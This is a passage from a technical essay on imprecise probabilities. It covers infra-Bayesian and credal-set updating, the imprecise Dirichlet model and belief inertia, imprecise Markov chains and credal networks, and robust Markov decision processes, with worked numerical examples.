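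|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | 0 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Under this rule, she should say now whatever she would have said after tails. If that is "heads", the rule holds her to a plan that guarantees only 0.25, although always saying "tails" guarantees 0.5. To find the best plan, she has to compare complete plans before the coin lands, and an agent who could store that plan and follow it would not need to update at all.

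The extra bookkeeping need not take much computation. The first step of the update is linear, so it creates no new corners. Aryal and colleagues update only the a-measures at the corners of the set, and their program does not have to list every possible history.

A more important drawback is that the updated values depend on what yellow would have paid, as well as on the evidence. Once the agent knows that the ball is not yellow, a bet on red is worth 1, 1/2 or 1/3 to her, depending on that payoff. The payoff also affects how she weighs hypotheses. Suppose she gives equal prior weight to the urn as described and to an urn with exactly 30 balls of each colour. The infra-Bayesian update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its own h(1; g) − h(0; g), which is the value under that hypothesis of having E pay 1 instead of 0. The original urn ends up with a weight of 0.6 if yellow pays 1, and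 1/3 if yellow pays 0. Someone who wants to report what the observation supports would do better to update every prior and publish the range.

The dependence is easier to defend for an agent that has to act. Hanany and Klibanoff credit the economist Mark Machina with the general point that if a person's preferences in one event depend on what she receives in others, consistent updating has to respect that dependence. A sceptic can still ask why the earlier self should prevail over the later one, who knows more. Kosoy replies that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule, and that a learning algorithm's guarantees are stated from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm built to meet them should keep to that standpoint. She grants that an earlier self may sometimes have reason to trust later reasoning more than its own. Her answer is persuasive for a designer who wants a guarantee that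 holds from the start, but it doesn't show that a person who changes her mind in the urn example is irrational.

### Remedies that keep sets of probabilities

Hanany and Klibanoff keep ordinary credal sets and apply Bayes' rule to only some of the priors. Their rules require the updated set to include a prior under which the chosen plan is still the best available, and to exclude any prior under which the plan has a lower expected value than it has under that one. When yellow pays 1, the largest such set keeps the priors with q of at least 1/3. Blue then has a probability between 1/2 and 2/3, so the agent bets on it as planned. When yellow pays 0, the set keeps the priors with q of at most 1/3, and the agent bets on red.

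The selection must also depend on which options are available. Suppose that once the agent hears the ball is not yellow, she may take a sure payoff of 0.6 instead of betting. Her best plans don't change. But to keep her betting on red in one problem, every distribution in the updated set must give red a probability of at least 0.6, and to keep her betting on blue in the other, every distribution must give blue at least 0.6. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no consistent rule of this type can ignore the available options. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends dynamically consistent updating to variational preferences, the kind that add a penalty to each prior's expected utility.

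They also prove that no rule whose output is a set of probabilities can always preserve the ranking of all feasible plans that agree outside E, so they require only that the chosen plan remain optimal. The infra-Bayesian rule preserves the whole ranking without needing a list of options, because its output need not be a credal set. For example, when yellow pays 1/2, the updated infradistribution assigns the value 3/4 to a sure payoff of 1/2, which no set of probabilities can do.

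In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed restricting the credal set instead. They fix in advance the sequence of observations the agent may make and require the set to be rectangular, so that the probability of an observation does not limit what the agent may believe after it. Updating every prior is then dynamically consistent. Hanany and Klibanoff show that, in this case, the largest updated sets their own rules allow are the same as those produced by updating every prior.

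The urn's set is not rectangular for the report about yellow. Making it rectangular would require combining every probability of "not yellow", from 1/3 to 1, with every updated probability of red, also from 1/3 to 1. Red could then have any probability from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red. The value of betting on "blue or yellow" would fall from 2/3 to 0, so she would plan to bet on red from the start. Her choices would be consistent, but the larger set discards the information that made her original plan good.

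### Giving up a complete ranking, or consistency itself

If the agent prefers one option to another only when it is better under every prior, she can update every prior and remain consistent. In the urn, neither bet is better under every prior before or after the report, so she never comes to prefer leaving her plan. The economist Truman Bewley introduced preferences of this kind. In *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium*, Zierhut (2019) uses them in a model of markets and finds that updating every prior guarantees dynamic consistency. New information can still create new uncertainty in this model, as it does in dilation. These preferences also give the agent no way to choose the plan, which is the problem maximin was meant to solve.

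Finally, an agent can predict that she will change her mind and treat her later choices as constraints on her plan, an approach that goes back to Robert Strotz in the 1950s. When yellow pays $1, she foresees that she will bet on red after the report, so the problem is worth only 1/3 to her. If she could commit to blue before the draw, it would be worth 2/3, so she would pay up to 33 cents to do so.

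## Can an agent learn when it starts from near-ignorance?

An agent never learns if it starts from the vacuous set, which excludes no prior, and updates every prior in it, even though that set seems the natural choice for an agent with no evidence. Walley proposed starting from **near-ignorance** instead, where the agent has no opinion about the next observation but its set of priors has enough structure for it to learn from that observation. The agent can then learn if it observes outcomes without error, but it can fail to learn anything if there is any chance of error.

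### Why a vacuous set never narrows

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ, and the agent's set contains every distribution over θ. One of these distributions puts all its probability on θ = 0.01. Bayes' rule leaves it unchanged after 7 heads in 10 flips, because every other value of θ started with zero probability, so it still gives heads a probability of 0.01 on the next flip. Any distribution that puts all its probability on 0.99, or on another value strictly between 0 and 1, also stays unchanged. The agent's range for the probability of heads on the next flip therefore runs from 0 to 1 both before and after the data, and even 10,000 flips would not narrow it.

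Excluding distributions that allow only one value does not help, because a smooth distribution can be concentrated so tightly around 0.01 that ten flips barely change it. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues credit Walley with a very general proof that vacuous beliefs stay vacuous whatever the data (*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, 2009).

Two principles give a reason why someone might want to start with a vacuous opinion about the next observation. The symmetry principle says that an ignorant person should not favour one outcome over another. The embedding principle says that her probability for an event should not depend on how she divides up the other possibilities. A uniform distribution violates the second principle, because it gives "red" a probability of 1/2 if the possible colours are red and not red, but 1/3 if they are red, blue and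 anything else. Walley proved that only the vacuous model satisfies both principles.

A near-ignorant set of priors over the unknown chances gives vacuous expectations to some functions of those chances, but not to all of them. These functions include the chance of each outcome, so the model is still vacuous about the next observation.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's best-known near-ignorant set is the **imprecise Dirichlet model**. Suppose each trial has one of k outcomes, with unknown chances θ₁, …, θₖ. A Dirichlet prior has a density proportional to

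θ₁^(st₁ − 1) × … × θₖ^(stₖ − 1),

where s is positive and the tᵢ are positive and sum to 1. The prior probability of outcome i on the next trial is tᵢ. The model fixes s and includes the priors for every choice of the tᵢ, so each outcome's probability can be anything between 0 and 1.

If outcome i occurs nᵢ times in N trials, the data have a likelihood of θ₁^n₁ × … × θₖ^nₖ. Multiplying this by the prior adds nᵢ to each exponent, so the result is another Dirichlet distribution, with nᵢ + stᵢ in place of stᵢ. The probability of outcome i on the next trial becomes

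(nᵢ + stᵢ)/(N + s).

As tᵢ goes from 0 to 1, this rises from nᵢ/(N + s) to (nᵢ + s)/(N + s). With 7 successes in 10 trials and s = 2, the interval is 7/12 to 9/12, or 0.583 to 0.75. Its width is s/(N + s), which falls from 0.167 after 10 trials to 0.002 after 1,000.

For a gamble f on the next trial, the lower expectation is

(the sum of f over the N observed outcomes + s × min f)/(N + s).

This is the lower expectation of a contamination class whose reference distribution is the observed frequencies and whose contaminated fraction is s/(N + s). With s = 4, the model produces the three-corner set discussed earlier, with minimum probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, after 2, 3 and 1 observations of the three outcomes.

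The agent can learn because she is not ignorant about everything. With two outcomes, the probability that the first two trials differ is 2st₁t₂/(s + 1), which is at most 1/3 when s = 2. Before seeing any data, she would therefore pay up to 67 cents for a $1 bet that the first two flips of an unknown coin match, but nothing for a bet on heads or a bet on tails. If she knew only that the flips were independent with the same unknown bias, she could not rule out a fair coin and would pay at most 50 cents for the bet that they match.

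### Choosing s

We can think of s as the number of imaginary trials with unspecified outcomes. A larger s means slower learning. Bradley (2022) says in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that the speed of learning is arguably a matter of taste rather than rationality.

One way to choose s is to check which standard priors the model covers. According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Haldane's prior corresponds to s = 0, Perks's to s = 1, Jeffreys' to s = k/2 and the uniform prior to s = k. The interval for a larger s contains the interval for a smaller one, so s = 2 covers all four priors when there are two outcomes, but not when there are ten. If one of ten outcomes occurs in 7 of 10 trials, the uniform prior gives it a probability of 8/20 = 0.4, which is below the model's lower bound of 0.583 for s = 2.

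The choice of s matters most when an outcome has never occurred. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds that learning is then too fast with s = 2. Suppose engineers put the probability of a failure at no more than 0.05 and then see no failures in ten trials. With s = 2, the upper bound drops to 0.1/12, or about 0.008. Yet if the probability were 0.05, ten trials without a failure would happen about 60% of the time.

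That paper also considers letting s vary within a range, which makes the interval wider when the data conflict with the prior. For example, if tᵢ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and s between 1 and 10, five successes in ten trials give an interval from 0.45 to 0.55, but ten successes give one from 0.70 to 0.96. If s were fixed at 10, both intervals would have a width of 0.1, so the width would not show that the second result conflicted with the prior.

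### Dividing up the outcomes

The model's main attraction is that its answers do not depend on how we classify the other outcomes. Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, considers a bag of marbles whose possible colours are unknown in advance. One of six draws is red. With s = 2, the probability of red on the next draw lies between 1/8 and 3/8, however many other colours are possible. A uniform prior gives 1/4 if we list two colours, 1/5 if we list four and 1/8 if we list ten.

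Merging two colours adds their counts and their values of tᵢ. The merged value can still be anything between 0 and 1, so merging before updating gives the same interval as merging afterwards. But this invariance holds only if s stays the same when the number of categories changes, which rules out matching s to the uniform prior each time.

### Observations that are sometimes wrong

Piatti and colleagues study what happens when the agent can observe outcomes only imperfectly. In their example, the agent wants to know the proportion θ of people who are ill, but she sees only the results of a medical test with known error rates. Each person's health is a **latent variable**, meaning one that she cannot observe directly.

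The researchers prove that if the probability of the data is positive for every θ and varies continuously with θ, then any function of θ that had a vacuous expectation before the data still has one afterwards. A test with false positives and false negatives meets this condition, because any series of results is possible even if everyone is healthy or everyone is ill. So after any number of tests, the agent's probability that the next person is ill still ranges from 0 to 1.

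The table gives the updated probability that the next person is ill after a single positive result, for several priors in the set with s = 2. In the last column, the test is wrong 1% of the time for both the ill and the healthy.

| Prior probability of illness | After a positive from a perfect test | After a positive from a 1% error test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.372 |
| 0.01 | 0.340 | 0.173 |
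| 0.001 | 0.334 | 0.031 |
| 0.0001 | 0.333 | 0.003 |

If the test is perfect, a positive result is impossible when θ = 0, so even a prior concentrated near zero has to change, and the lower probability rises from 0 to 1/3. If the test can be wrong, a positive result is probably an error under a prior concentrated near zero, so that prior hardly changes. More positive results make error a less plausible explanation, but the set always contains another prior so close to zero that they hardly change it.

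Piatti and colleagues find exactly when learning is possible in the imprecise Dirichlet model. An outcome's upper probability falls below 1 only if the agent sees a result that this outcome could not have produced. Its lower probability rises above 0 only if she sees a result that no other outcome could have produced. A positive result on a test without false positives would therefore raise the lower probability of illness, but if the test could miss an illness, the upper probability would stay at 1.

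The size of the error rate makes no difference as long as it is positive. Someone with a single prior can usually ignore a one-in-a-million error, but the same error prevents a near-ignorant agent from learning anything.

Predicting test results instead of illness doesn't help either. If both error rates are 10%, the chance of a positive result must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and a near-ignorant set that satisfies these limits continues to span the whole range. If the agent applies the usual model to the results without these limits, she can get impossible answers. After ten negative results, the model gives a positive result a probability between 0 and 0.167, which becomes a probability of illness between −0.125 and 0.083 after correcting for the error rates.

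In practice, people who use the model assume perfect observations, and the model has produced useful results in several applications. Piatti and colleagues call this a paradox and leave it open. The likely explanation is that the assumption has the same effect as excluding extreme priors. It makes data impossible under the extreme values of θ, so the data can now shift priors near those values. This suggests that the practical successes do not support near-ignorance as a description of users' beliefs.

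The researchers themselves propose excluding the extreme priors openly. If the set above contains only priors that give illness a probability of at least 0.01, one positive result from the imperfect test raises the lower probability to 0.173. With this restriction, the agent has to be willing to pay up to one cent for a $1 bet on illness before she has any evidence. This seems a small commitment, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing the minimum probability.

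### Belief inertia

Philosophers call the same problem **belief inertia**. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder examines an example from James Joyce in which someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and therefore includes every prior over it in her credal set. After 500 heads and 500 tails, her probability of heads on the next flip is still anywhere between 0 and 1. Joyce accepts this result because he thinks a person can learn from data only if she has prior views about how the data should change her mind, and here she has none.

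For those who disagree, Joyce also mentions a possible solution, which is to require each prior to give heads a probability within some narrower interval and to leave no range of biases with zero probability. Vallinder proves that even then, the range never becomes narrower than it was at the start, because for any data and any value in the original interval, some allowed prior ends up giving heads that probability. Suppose the interval is 0.4 to 0.6, and the coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 flips. A prior with t = 0.41 and s = 11,250 satisfies both requirements, but it gives heads on the next flip a probability of only (4,612.5 + 900)/12,250 = 0.45.

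Joyce's restriction limits t by keeping it away from 0 and 1 and leaves s free, whereas the imprecise Dirichlet model limits s by keeping it between two positive numbers and leaves t free. The table compares them for two outcomes.

| Priors in the set | Exact observations | Observations with errors |
|---|---|---|
| s fixed, t free | the range narrows | the range stays at 0 to 1 |
| t limited, s free | the range keeps at least its original width | the range keeps at least its original width |
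| both limited | the range narrows | the range narrows |

In a draft of his paper, Vallinder suggests that learning would be possible if neither st nor s(1 − t) could be more than m times the other. But this condition limits only t, so his own theorem still rules out learning.

Bradley points out in *Coherence, Learning and Invariance* that when s and t are both free, every prior in the set converges to the coin's true bias with probability 1, yet the range stays at 0 to 1 after any finite amount of data. The range stays this wide because no sample is large enough to bring all the priors close to the true bias.

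Vallinder argues more broadly that inertia affects nearly everything for someone who, like Joyce, adopts imprecise probabilities to avoid going beyond the evidence. Such a person must start with every prior that is compatible with having no evidence. A rule such as "match your probability to the known chance" does not help, because it applies only once she knows the chance. She also cannot appeal to a coin's symmetry without some confidence in the physical theory that makes symmetry relevant, and she starts with no opinion about that theory. Vallinder concludes that her probability for any claim will range from 0 to 1 unless her evidence logically settles the claim.

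This is a strong objection to the demand that a set include everything the evidence permits, but not to credal sets as such. A defender of credal sets can say that some initial sets are more rational than others, as many Bayesians say about single priors. Vallinder replies that she would still have to show that the rational sets avoid inertia. He adds that if she may choose her initial set, she loses much of her advantage over a Bayesian who may choose a prior. That seems right, although she can still choose a set that goes less far beyond the evidence than a single prior does. In *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, Xu (2025) raises another problem with inertia, which is that a person's beliefs may depend on whether she thinks of a new possibility before or after she gets the evidence.

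### Discarding priors that predicted badly

Another remedy keeps the large initial set and changes the update rule. In a version that Vallinder discusses, the agent discards any prior that assigned the new evidence a probability below a fixed threshold, and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. He notes that this can leave her with no priors. For example, every prior might assign a detailed record of 1,000 fair coin flips a probability below the threshold.

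The order of the evidence can also affect whether the agent keeps a prior. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, a prior gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.2, and B can occur only if A does. If the agent learns A first, she keeps the prior, which then gives B a probability of 0.4, so she still keeps it after learning B. If she learns B first, she discards the prior.

A relative threshold avoids both difficulties. The agent can keep only the priors that gave her whole record at least, say, a tenth of the highest probability any prior in the set gave it. After one positive result from the imperfect medical test, this rule removes the priors that gave illness a probability below about 0.09, and the lower probability of illness rises from 0 to 0.36. But the agent then rules out those priors on a single result, when Bayes' rule would only have revised them. *Learning by Ignoring the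 Most Wrong* also restores learning by modifying the update rule, and acknowledges that the modified rule satisfies only a weaker form of coherence.

### Learning with imprecise hypotheses

Infra-Bayesian learners mostly avoid this kind of inertia because they usually start with a single ordinary prior over hypotheses, not a near-ignorant set of priors. Suppose one hypothesis says that 1% of people are ill and another says that 70% are, with prior weights of 0.999 and 0.001. Two positive results from the test with a 1% error rate make the second hypothesis the more probable of the two, since each result multiplies its odds by about 35. A near-ignorant learner would also have to consider priors that give the second hypothesis even less weight, and these would keep the range of probabilities from narrowing. An infra-Bayesian learner's designer has to supply the initial weights, and so accepts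 the kind of prior opinion that near-ignorance was meant to avoid.

Inertia within a hypothesis is often deliberate. The hypothesis that every even-numbered flip lands heads doesn't constrain the odd-numbered flips, and no amount of data will change that. If the odd-numbered flips also have a pattern, the agent can learn it only if another hypothesis in the prior describes it. A completely vacuous hypothesis has no effect on the agent's choice, however large its weight, if every policy has the same worst payoff.

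An agent who puts no weights on her hypotheses and applies maximin to their union has no reason to learn. Suppose she guesses each flip of a coin with unknown bias and wins $1 whenever she is right. Guessing at random is a maximin policy, for the same reason that tossing a coin to choose between two opposite bets was, even though an agent who noticed that 90% of flips landed heads could win far more by guessing heads. A learner without a prior therefore needs a different standard, such as low regret under each hypothesis separately.

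## How do credal sets work in Markov chains, networks and decision processes?

An agent that acts over time needs hypotheses about whole sequences of events. One way to build them is to attach a small credal set to each possible situation and assume that the true distribution there belongs to that set. The models differ mainly in whether the distribution in one situation restricts which distributions are possible in others. Without such restrictions, lower expectations are usually easy to compute, but the resulting set of processes can be much larger than the evidence requires.

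### A machine that breaks down

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. An **imprecise Markov chain** gives each state a credal set of distributions over the next state. Suppose a machine is either working or broken. If it is working today, the chance that it will be broken tomorrow is between 0.1 and 0.3. If it is broken today, that chance is between 0.5 and 0.6.

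Let Q(x) be the credal set for state x, and let h assign a payoff to each state. The **lower transition operator** T turns h into a new function:

(Th)(x) = the minimum of E_q[h] over all q in Q(x).

Th(x) is the lower expectation of tomorrow's payoff h if today's state is x. For a bet that pays 1 in state b, Th is 0.1 in a and 0.5 in b. Applying T again gives the lower expectation two days ahead, which is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 from a and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 from b. The upper transition operator takes maximums instead of minimums. The table shows the resulting bounds on the probability that the machine is broken.

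| Days ahead | Lower, from a | Lower, from b | Upper, from a | Upper, from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.22 | 0.417 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 0.162 | 0.188 | 0.425 | 0.433 |
| Limit | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3/7 | 3/7 |

The starting state matters less each day. The long-run lower probability ℓ satisfies ℓ = 0.1(1 − ℓ) + 0.5ℓ, so ℓ = 1/6. The long-run upper probability u satisfies u = 0.3(1 − u) + 0.6u, so u = 3/7.

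De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008) show in *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* that this backward calculation gives exact bounds for every imprecise Markov chain. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the time needed to try every combination of local choices generally grows exponentially. The calculation requires lower expectations of gambles as well as lower probabilities of events. After one step, the bet on b has become a gamble worth 0.1 in a and 0.5 in b, and with three or more states, lower probabilities may not determine the lower expectation of such a gamble. Damjan Škulj's earlier method works forwards in time using the Choquet integral. It can give intervals that are too wide because, as de Cooman and colleagues explain, the bounds for a later day need not be 2-monotone even if every local set is.

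The processes in the set need not be Markov chains with fixed transition probabilities. Suppose a light switches between on and off every minute, but each time it may fail to switch with a probability of up to 0.1. It starts on, so without any failures it would be off after 21 minutes. It is most likely to be on then if it fails with probability 0.1 each minute until its first failure and never fails again. The probability that it is on is then 1 − 0.9²¹, or about 0.89. If the two failure probabilities, one for on and one for off, had to stay constant over time, this probability would be less than 1/2. *A study of imprecise Markov chains* (2014) states generally that an imprecise Markov chain is a collection of more general processes.

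The convergence in the table follows from a theorem about chains that De Cooman and colleagues call **regularly absorbing**. A chain is regularly absorbing if it meets two conditions. First, some group of states has a positive upper probability at every sufficiently late time, wherever the chain starts. Second, from any state outside the group, the lower probability of being in the group after some number of steps is positive. If a regularly absorbing chain has finitely many states and the same credal sets at every step, its lower and upper expectations converge to limits that do not depend on the initial credal set. The machine is regularly absorbing because every one-step transition has a positive upper probability.

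The bounds converge, but the process need not settle down. The probability that the machine is broken could keep drifting between 1/6 and 3/7 forever. If every state's credal set is vacuous, the theorem still applies, and the bounds converge to 0 and 1, even though one of the processes the chain allows never leaves its starting state. *A study of imprecise Markov chains* also proves ergodic theorems about averages along a single run, such as the share of days on which the machine is broken.

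### Networks and the meaning of independence

In a Bayesian network, arrows represent dependence between variables. Each variable has a probability distribution for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. A **credal network** replaces each of these distributions with a credal set. Missing arrows represent independence, which has several definitions when beliefs are sets of distributions.

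With a single distribution that gives every outcome positive probability, two variables are independent if their joint probabilities are products, or equivalently if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. These conditions are not equivalent for credal sets. **Strong independence** requires the joint credal set to be the convex hull of product distributions. **Epistemic irrelevance** requires only that learning one variable leaves the credal set for the other unchanged.

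Suppose each of two coins lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The table gives the range for the probability that the coins match, and the range for the probability of heads on each coin after someone sees how the other landed.

| Assumption | The coins match | Second coin, after seeing the first | First coin, after seeing the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong independence | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
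| First coin irrelevant to the second | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| Each irrelevant to the other | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

If the first coin is irrelevant to the second, nature can still give the second coin a 0.4 chance of heads when the first lands heads and a 0.6 chance when it lands tails. The coins then match with probability only 0.4. Irrelevance in one direction does not imply irrelevance in the other, since the second result gives information about the first. Even mutual irrelevance allows the coins to be correlated. For example, the distribution that gives 0.2 to each matching pair and 0.3 to each mismatched pair keeps every conditional probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

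Strong independence suits two coins with fixed, unknown biases and no physical connection. If a person can say only that the first result would not change her prices for bets on the second, irrelevance is the suitable assumption. She should then pay at most 40 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the two results match, compared with 48 cents under strong independence.

The choice also affects how hard it is to compute bounds. Under strong independence, a credal network is in effect a set of Bayesian networks, and some network made up of corner distributions attains the lower probability. However, 30 variables without parents, each with two corner distributions, already give more than a billion combinations. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) shows that inference under strong independence is NP-hard even for polytrees, which are networks without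 loops if one ignores the direction of the arrows. (For an NP-hard problem, no one knows an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.)

*On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) extends the hardness result to trees, where each variable has at most one parent, even if no variable has more than three values. Under epistemic irrelevance, polynomial algorithms exist for several kinds of inference on trees. These algorithms can choose the worst distribution separately at each point, as the lower transition operator does. Inference on polytrees is NP-hard under epistemic irrelevance too. For prediction in networks shaped like hidden Markov models, where one observes a chain only through noisy signals, strong independence and epistemic irrelevance give the same answer, so the fast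 algorithm works for both. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) notes that networks under epistemic irrelevance have received much less attention than those under strong independence.

### Adding decisions

In each state of a Markov decision process, an agent picks an action that affects its reward and the probabilities of the next state. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. Jay Satia and Roy Lave studied such processes with imprecise transition probabilities in 1973, as did Chelsea White and Hany Eldeib in 1994. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed the dynamic programming theory for what people now call **robust Markov decision processes**. Aryal and colleagues cite both 2005 papers in their work on infra-Bayesian reinforcement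 learning.

Let P(x, u) be the credal set for the next state y when the agent takes action u in state x. The **robust Bellman equation** is

v(x) = the maximum over u of the minimum over p in P(x, u) of E_p[r(x, u, y) + γv(y)],

where r is the reward and v(x) is the best total that the agent can guarantee from x. If the reward doesn't depend on y, the right-hand side is the largest value of r(x, u) + γ(T_u v)(x), where T_u is the lower transition operator for action u. Changing v by at most d in every state changes the right-hand side by at most γd. Repeated application therefore converges to a unique solution from any starting guess.

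Suppose the machine earns 1 on each day that starts with it working and nothing on other days, and γ is 0.9. On a working day, the owner can just run it, with the breakdown probabilities given above, or also service it at a cost of 0.2, which makes the probability of a breakdown exactly 0.1. In the worst case, servicing lowers that probability by 0.2. Servicing is worthwhile if 0.9 × 0.2 times the difference in value between a working and a broken machine exceeds 0.2, which requires a difference of more than 1.11. With two days left to plan for, the difference in value on the following day is only 1, so she should just run the machine. With three or more days left, the difference is at least 1.27, so she should service it.

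The table compares always running with always servicing over an unlimited future, starting with a working machine.

| Policy | Middle of each interval | Worst case, separate intervals | Worst case, linked intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 7.37 | 6.30 | 6.71 |
| Always service | 6.79 | 6.69 | 6.69 |

### Where rectangularity enters

In the last column of the table, a single unknown factor affects both intervals. Suppose heavy use raises the chance of a breakdown but also brings the repair crew sooner. With the lightest use, the machine breaks with probability 0.1 and stays broken with probability 0.6. With the heaviest use, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, and intermediate levels of use give pairs on the line between these two. Nature can no longer combine frequent breakdowns with slow repairs, and always running now guarantees more than always servicing. Solving the robust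 Bellman equation would still lead to servicing, because the equation takes a separate minimum in each state and so ignores the link between the two probabilities.

**Rectangularity** makes it valid to take the minimums separately. In an **s-rectangular** set, nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states. In an **sa-rectangular** set, its choice for one action also does not restrict its choice for another action in the same state. Epstein and Schneider used a condition of the same form, with observations in place of states, to secure dynamic consistency.

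Which of the two conditions holds determines whether randomising helps. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example where one action leads to a good state with probability p and another does so with probability 1 − p, where p is unknown. The good state yields a reward of 1, the bad state yields nothing, and both states lead back to the start. If one value of p governs both actions, a fair coin toss guarantees a probability of 1/2 of reaching the good state, as it did for the two opposite bets. If nature can choose a distribution for each action separately, no policy guarantees any reward. In general, s-rectangular sets may require randomised policies, but for sa-rectangular sets some deterministic policy is always optimal. The best policy for an s-rectangular set may require irrational probabilities even when every number in the problem is an integer or a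 simple fraction. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent should choose one of two actions with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

The same example shows that the best guarantee also depends on whether p can change between visits. Suppose p is either 0 or 1 and never changes. The agent can toss a coin once, see where it ends up, and choose the right action from then on. With γ = 0.9, this policy guarantees about 4.29, while tossing a coin on every visit guarantees 2.37. If p can take a new value on each visit, the first result gives no information about later ones, and 2.37 is the best guarantee.

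Allowing every fixed p between 0 and 1 also lowers the guarantee to 2.37, because at p = 1/2 the agent has nothing useful to learn. The earlier result that taking a convex hull leaves lower expectations unchanged still holds, but it applies to averages of distributions over complete histories. In an even mixture of "p is always 0" and "p is always 1", the agent can still learn which is true, unlike in a process with p = 1/2 on each visit. Averaging transition probabilities can therefore add processes outside the convex hull of the original distributions over histories.

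Grand-Clément proves that if nature can choose again at each step after seeing the state, any set of transition probabilities is equivalent to the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. The link between the machine's breakdowns and repairs therefore protects the owner only if the level of use stays fixed. If use could be heavy whenever the machine was working and light whenever it was broken, running it would again guarantee only 6.30.

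### The cost of keeping the links

Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that, without rectangularity, optimal policies may have to depend on the whole history, and computing the worst case of even one fixed policy is strongly NP-hard.

Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that computing the worst case is NP-hard. A traveller with no decisions to make starts at home, moves between n towns along one-way roads, and earns 1 whenever she is at home. Nature picks fixed probabilities for the roads out of each town, but the probabilities on the roads into each town must also add up to 1. This condition links the towns and implies that her average time to return home is at most n steps. For a given average, variation in the return time raises her expected discounted reward. With discount factor γ, the reward is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ),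 and it equals this bound only if she always returns after exactly n steps. Nature can arrange this if and only if some round trip visits every town once. Computing the worst case would therefore determine whether such a trip exists, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that essentially no condition less restrictive than rectangularity allows the Bellman equation to work. If the equation gives the right value for every reward function, discount factor and starting distribution, the convex hull of the set must be s-rectangular. Some other sets work when rewards do not depend on the next state. But Grand-Clément finds that non-rectangular sets compatible with dynamic programming don't give a genuinely different assessment of how policies perform.

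*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) works on non-rectangular sets directly, and attributes their difficulty to the lack of a contractive Bellman operator. In Grand-Clément's more precise account, the operator exists and contracts for any compact set, but its solution may be the value of a different problem, as it was for the machine with linked intervals. A designer can still use that solution as a safe lower bound, but doing so sometimes leads to a worse policy.

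### Nature as a second player

A robust decision process in which nature chooses anew at each step is equivalent to a zero-sum stochastic game, as Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. The agent chooses an action, nature chooses a distribution from the credal set, and the agent's gain is nature's loss. If each credal set has finitely many corners, nature needs only finitely many moves, since it can produce every other distribution in the set by choosing at random among the corners. To turn a game into a robust decision process, we replace the opponent's moves with the distributions they produce. If the reward depends directly on the opponent's move, we include the reward in the description of the next state.

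The two kinds of rectangularity correspond to two orders of play. In the sa-rectangular case, nature moves after seeing the agent's action, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. In the s-rectangular case, the agent and nature move simultaneously, as in matching pennies. The equivalence lets results about games apply to robust decision processes.

### From a decision process to a causal law

An infra-Bayesian **causal law** assigns each policy a set of distributions over histories. Every robust decision process with convex sets P(x, u) determines a causal law. For a given policy, the set contains every distribution over histories that can result from choosing a transition distribution from P(x, u) at each step, where each choice may depend on the past. The policy's guaranteed value is the lower expectation of its discounted reward over this set.

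Some causal laws do not come from a robust decision process of this kind. One example is the hypothesis that p is always 0 or always 1, unless we add a hidden state that records p. A causal law can also let the environment respond to the agent's whole policy. Suppose in the earlier game with two questions, a benevolent Omega asks one that the player will get right, if there is one. The player then wins $1.10 three quarters of the time and loses $1 otherwise, for an average gain of 57.5 cents. A causal law can represent this rule because it takes the player's answers to both questions as input. In a decision process, Omega asks the question before the player acts, so its choice cannot depend on answers she has not yet given. If the process leaves Omega's choice open, it also allows a hostile Omega, so the player declines.

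Appel and Kosoy use hypotheses that assign a credal set over observations to each action. An action may be a complete policy for one episode, and an observation may be everything that happens in that episode, so these hypotheses include causal laws for single episodes. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities describe a household robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but only a set of distributions can describe how people will behave, partly because people may react to what the robot did before.

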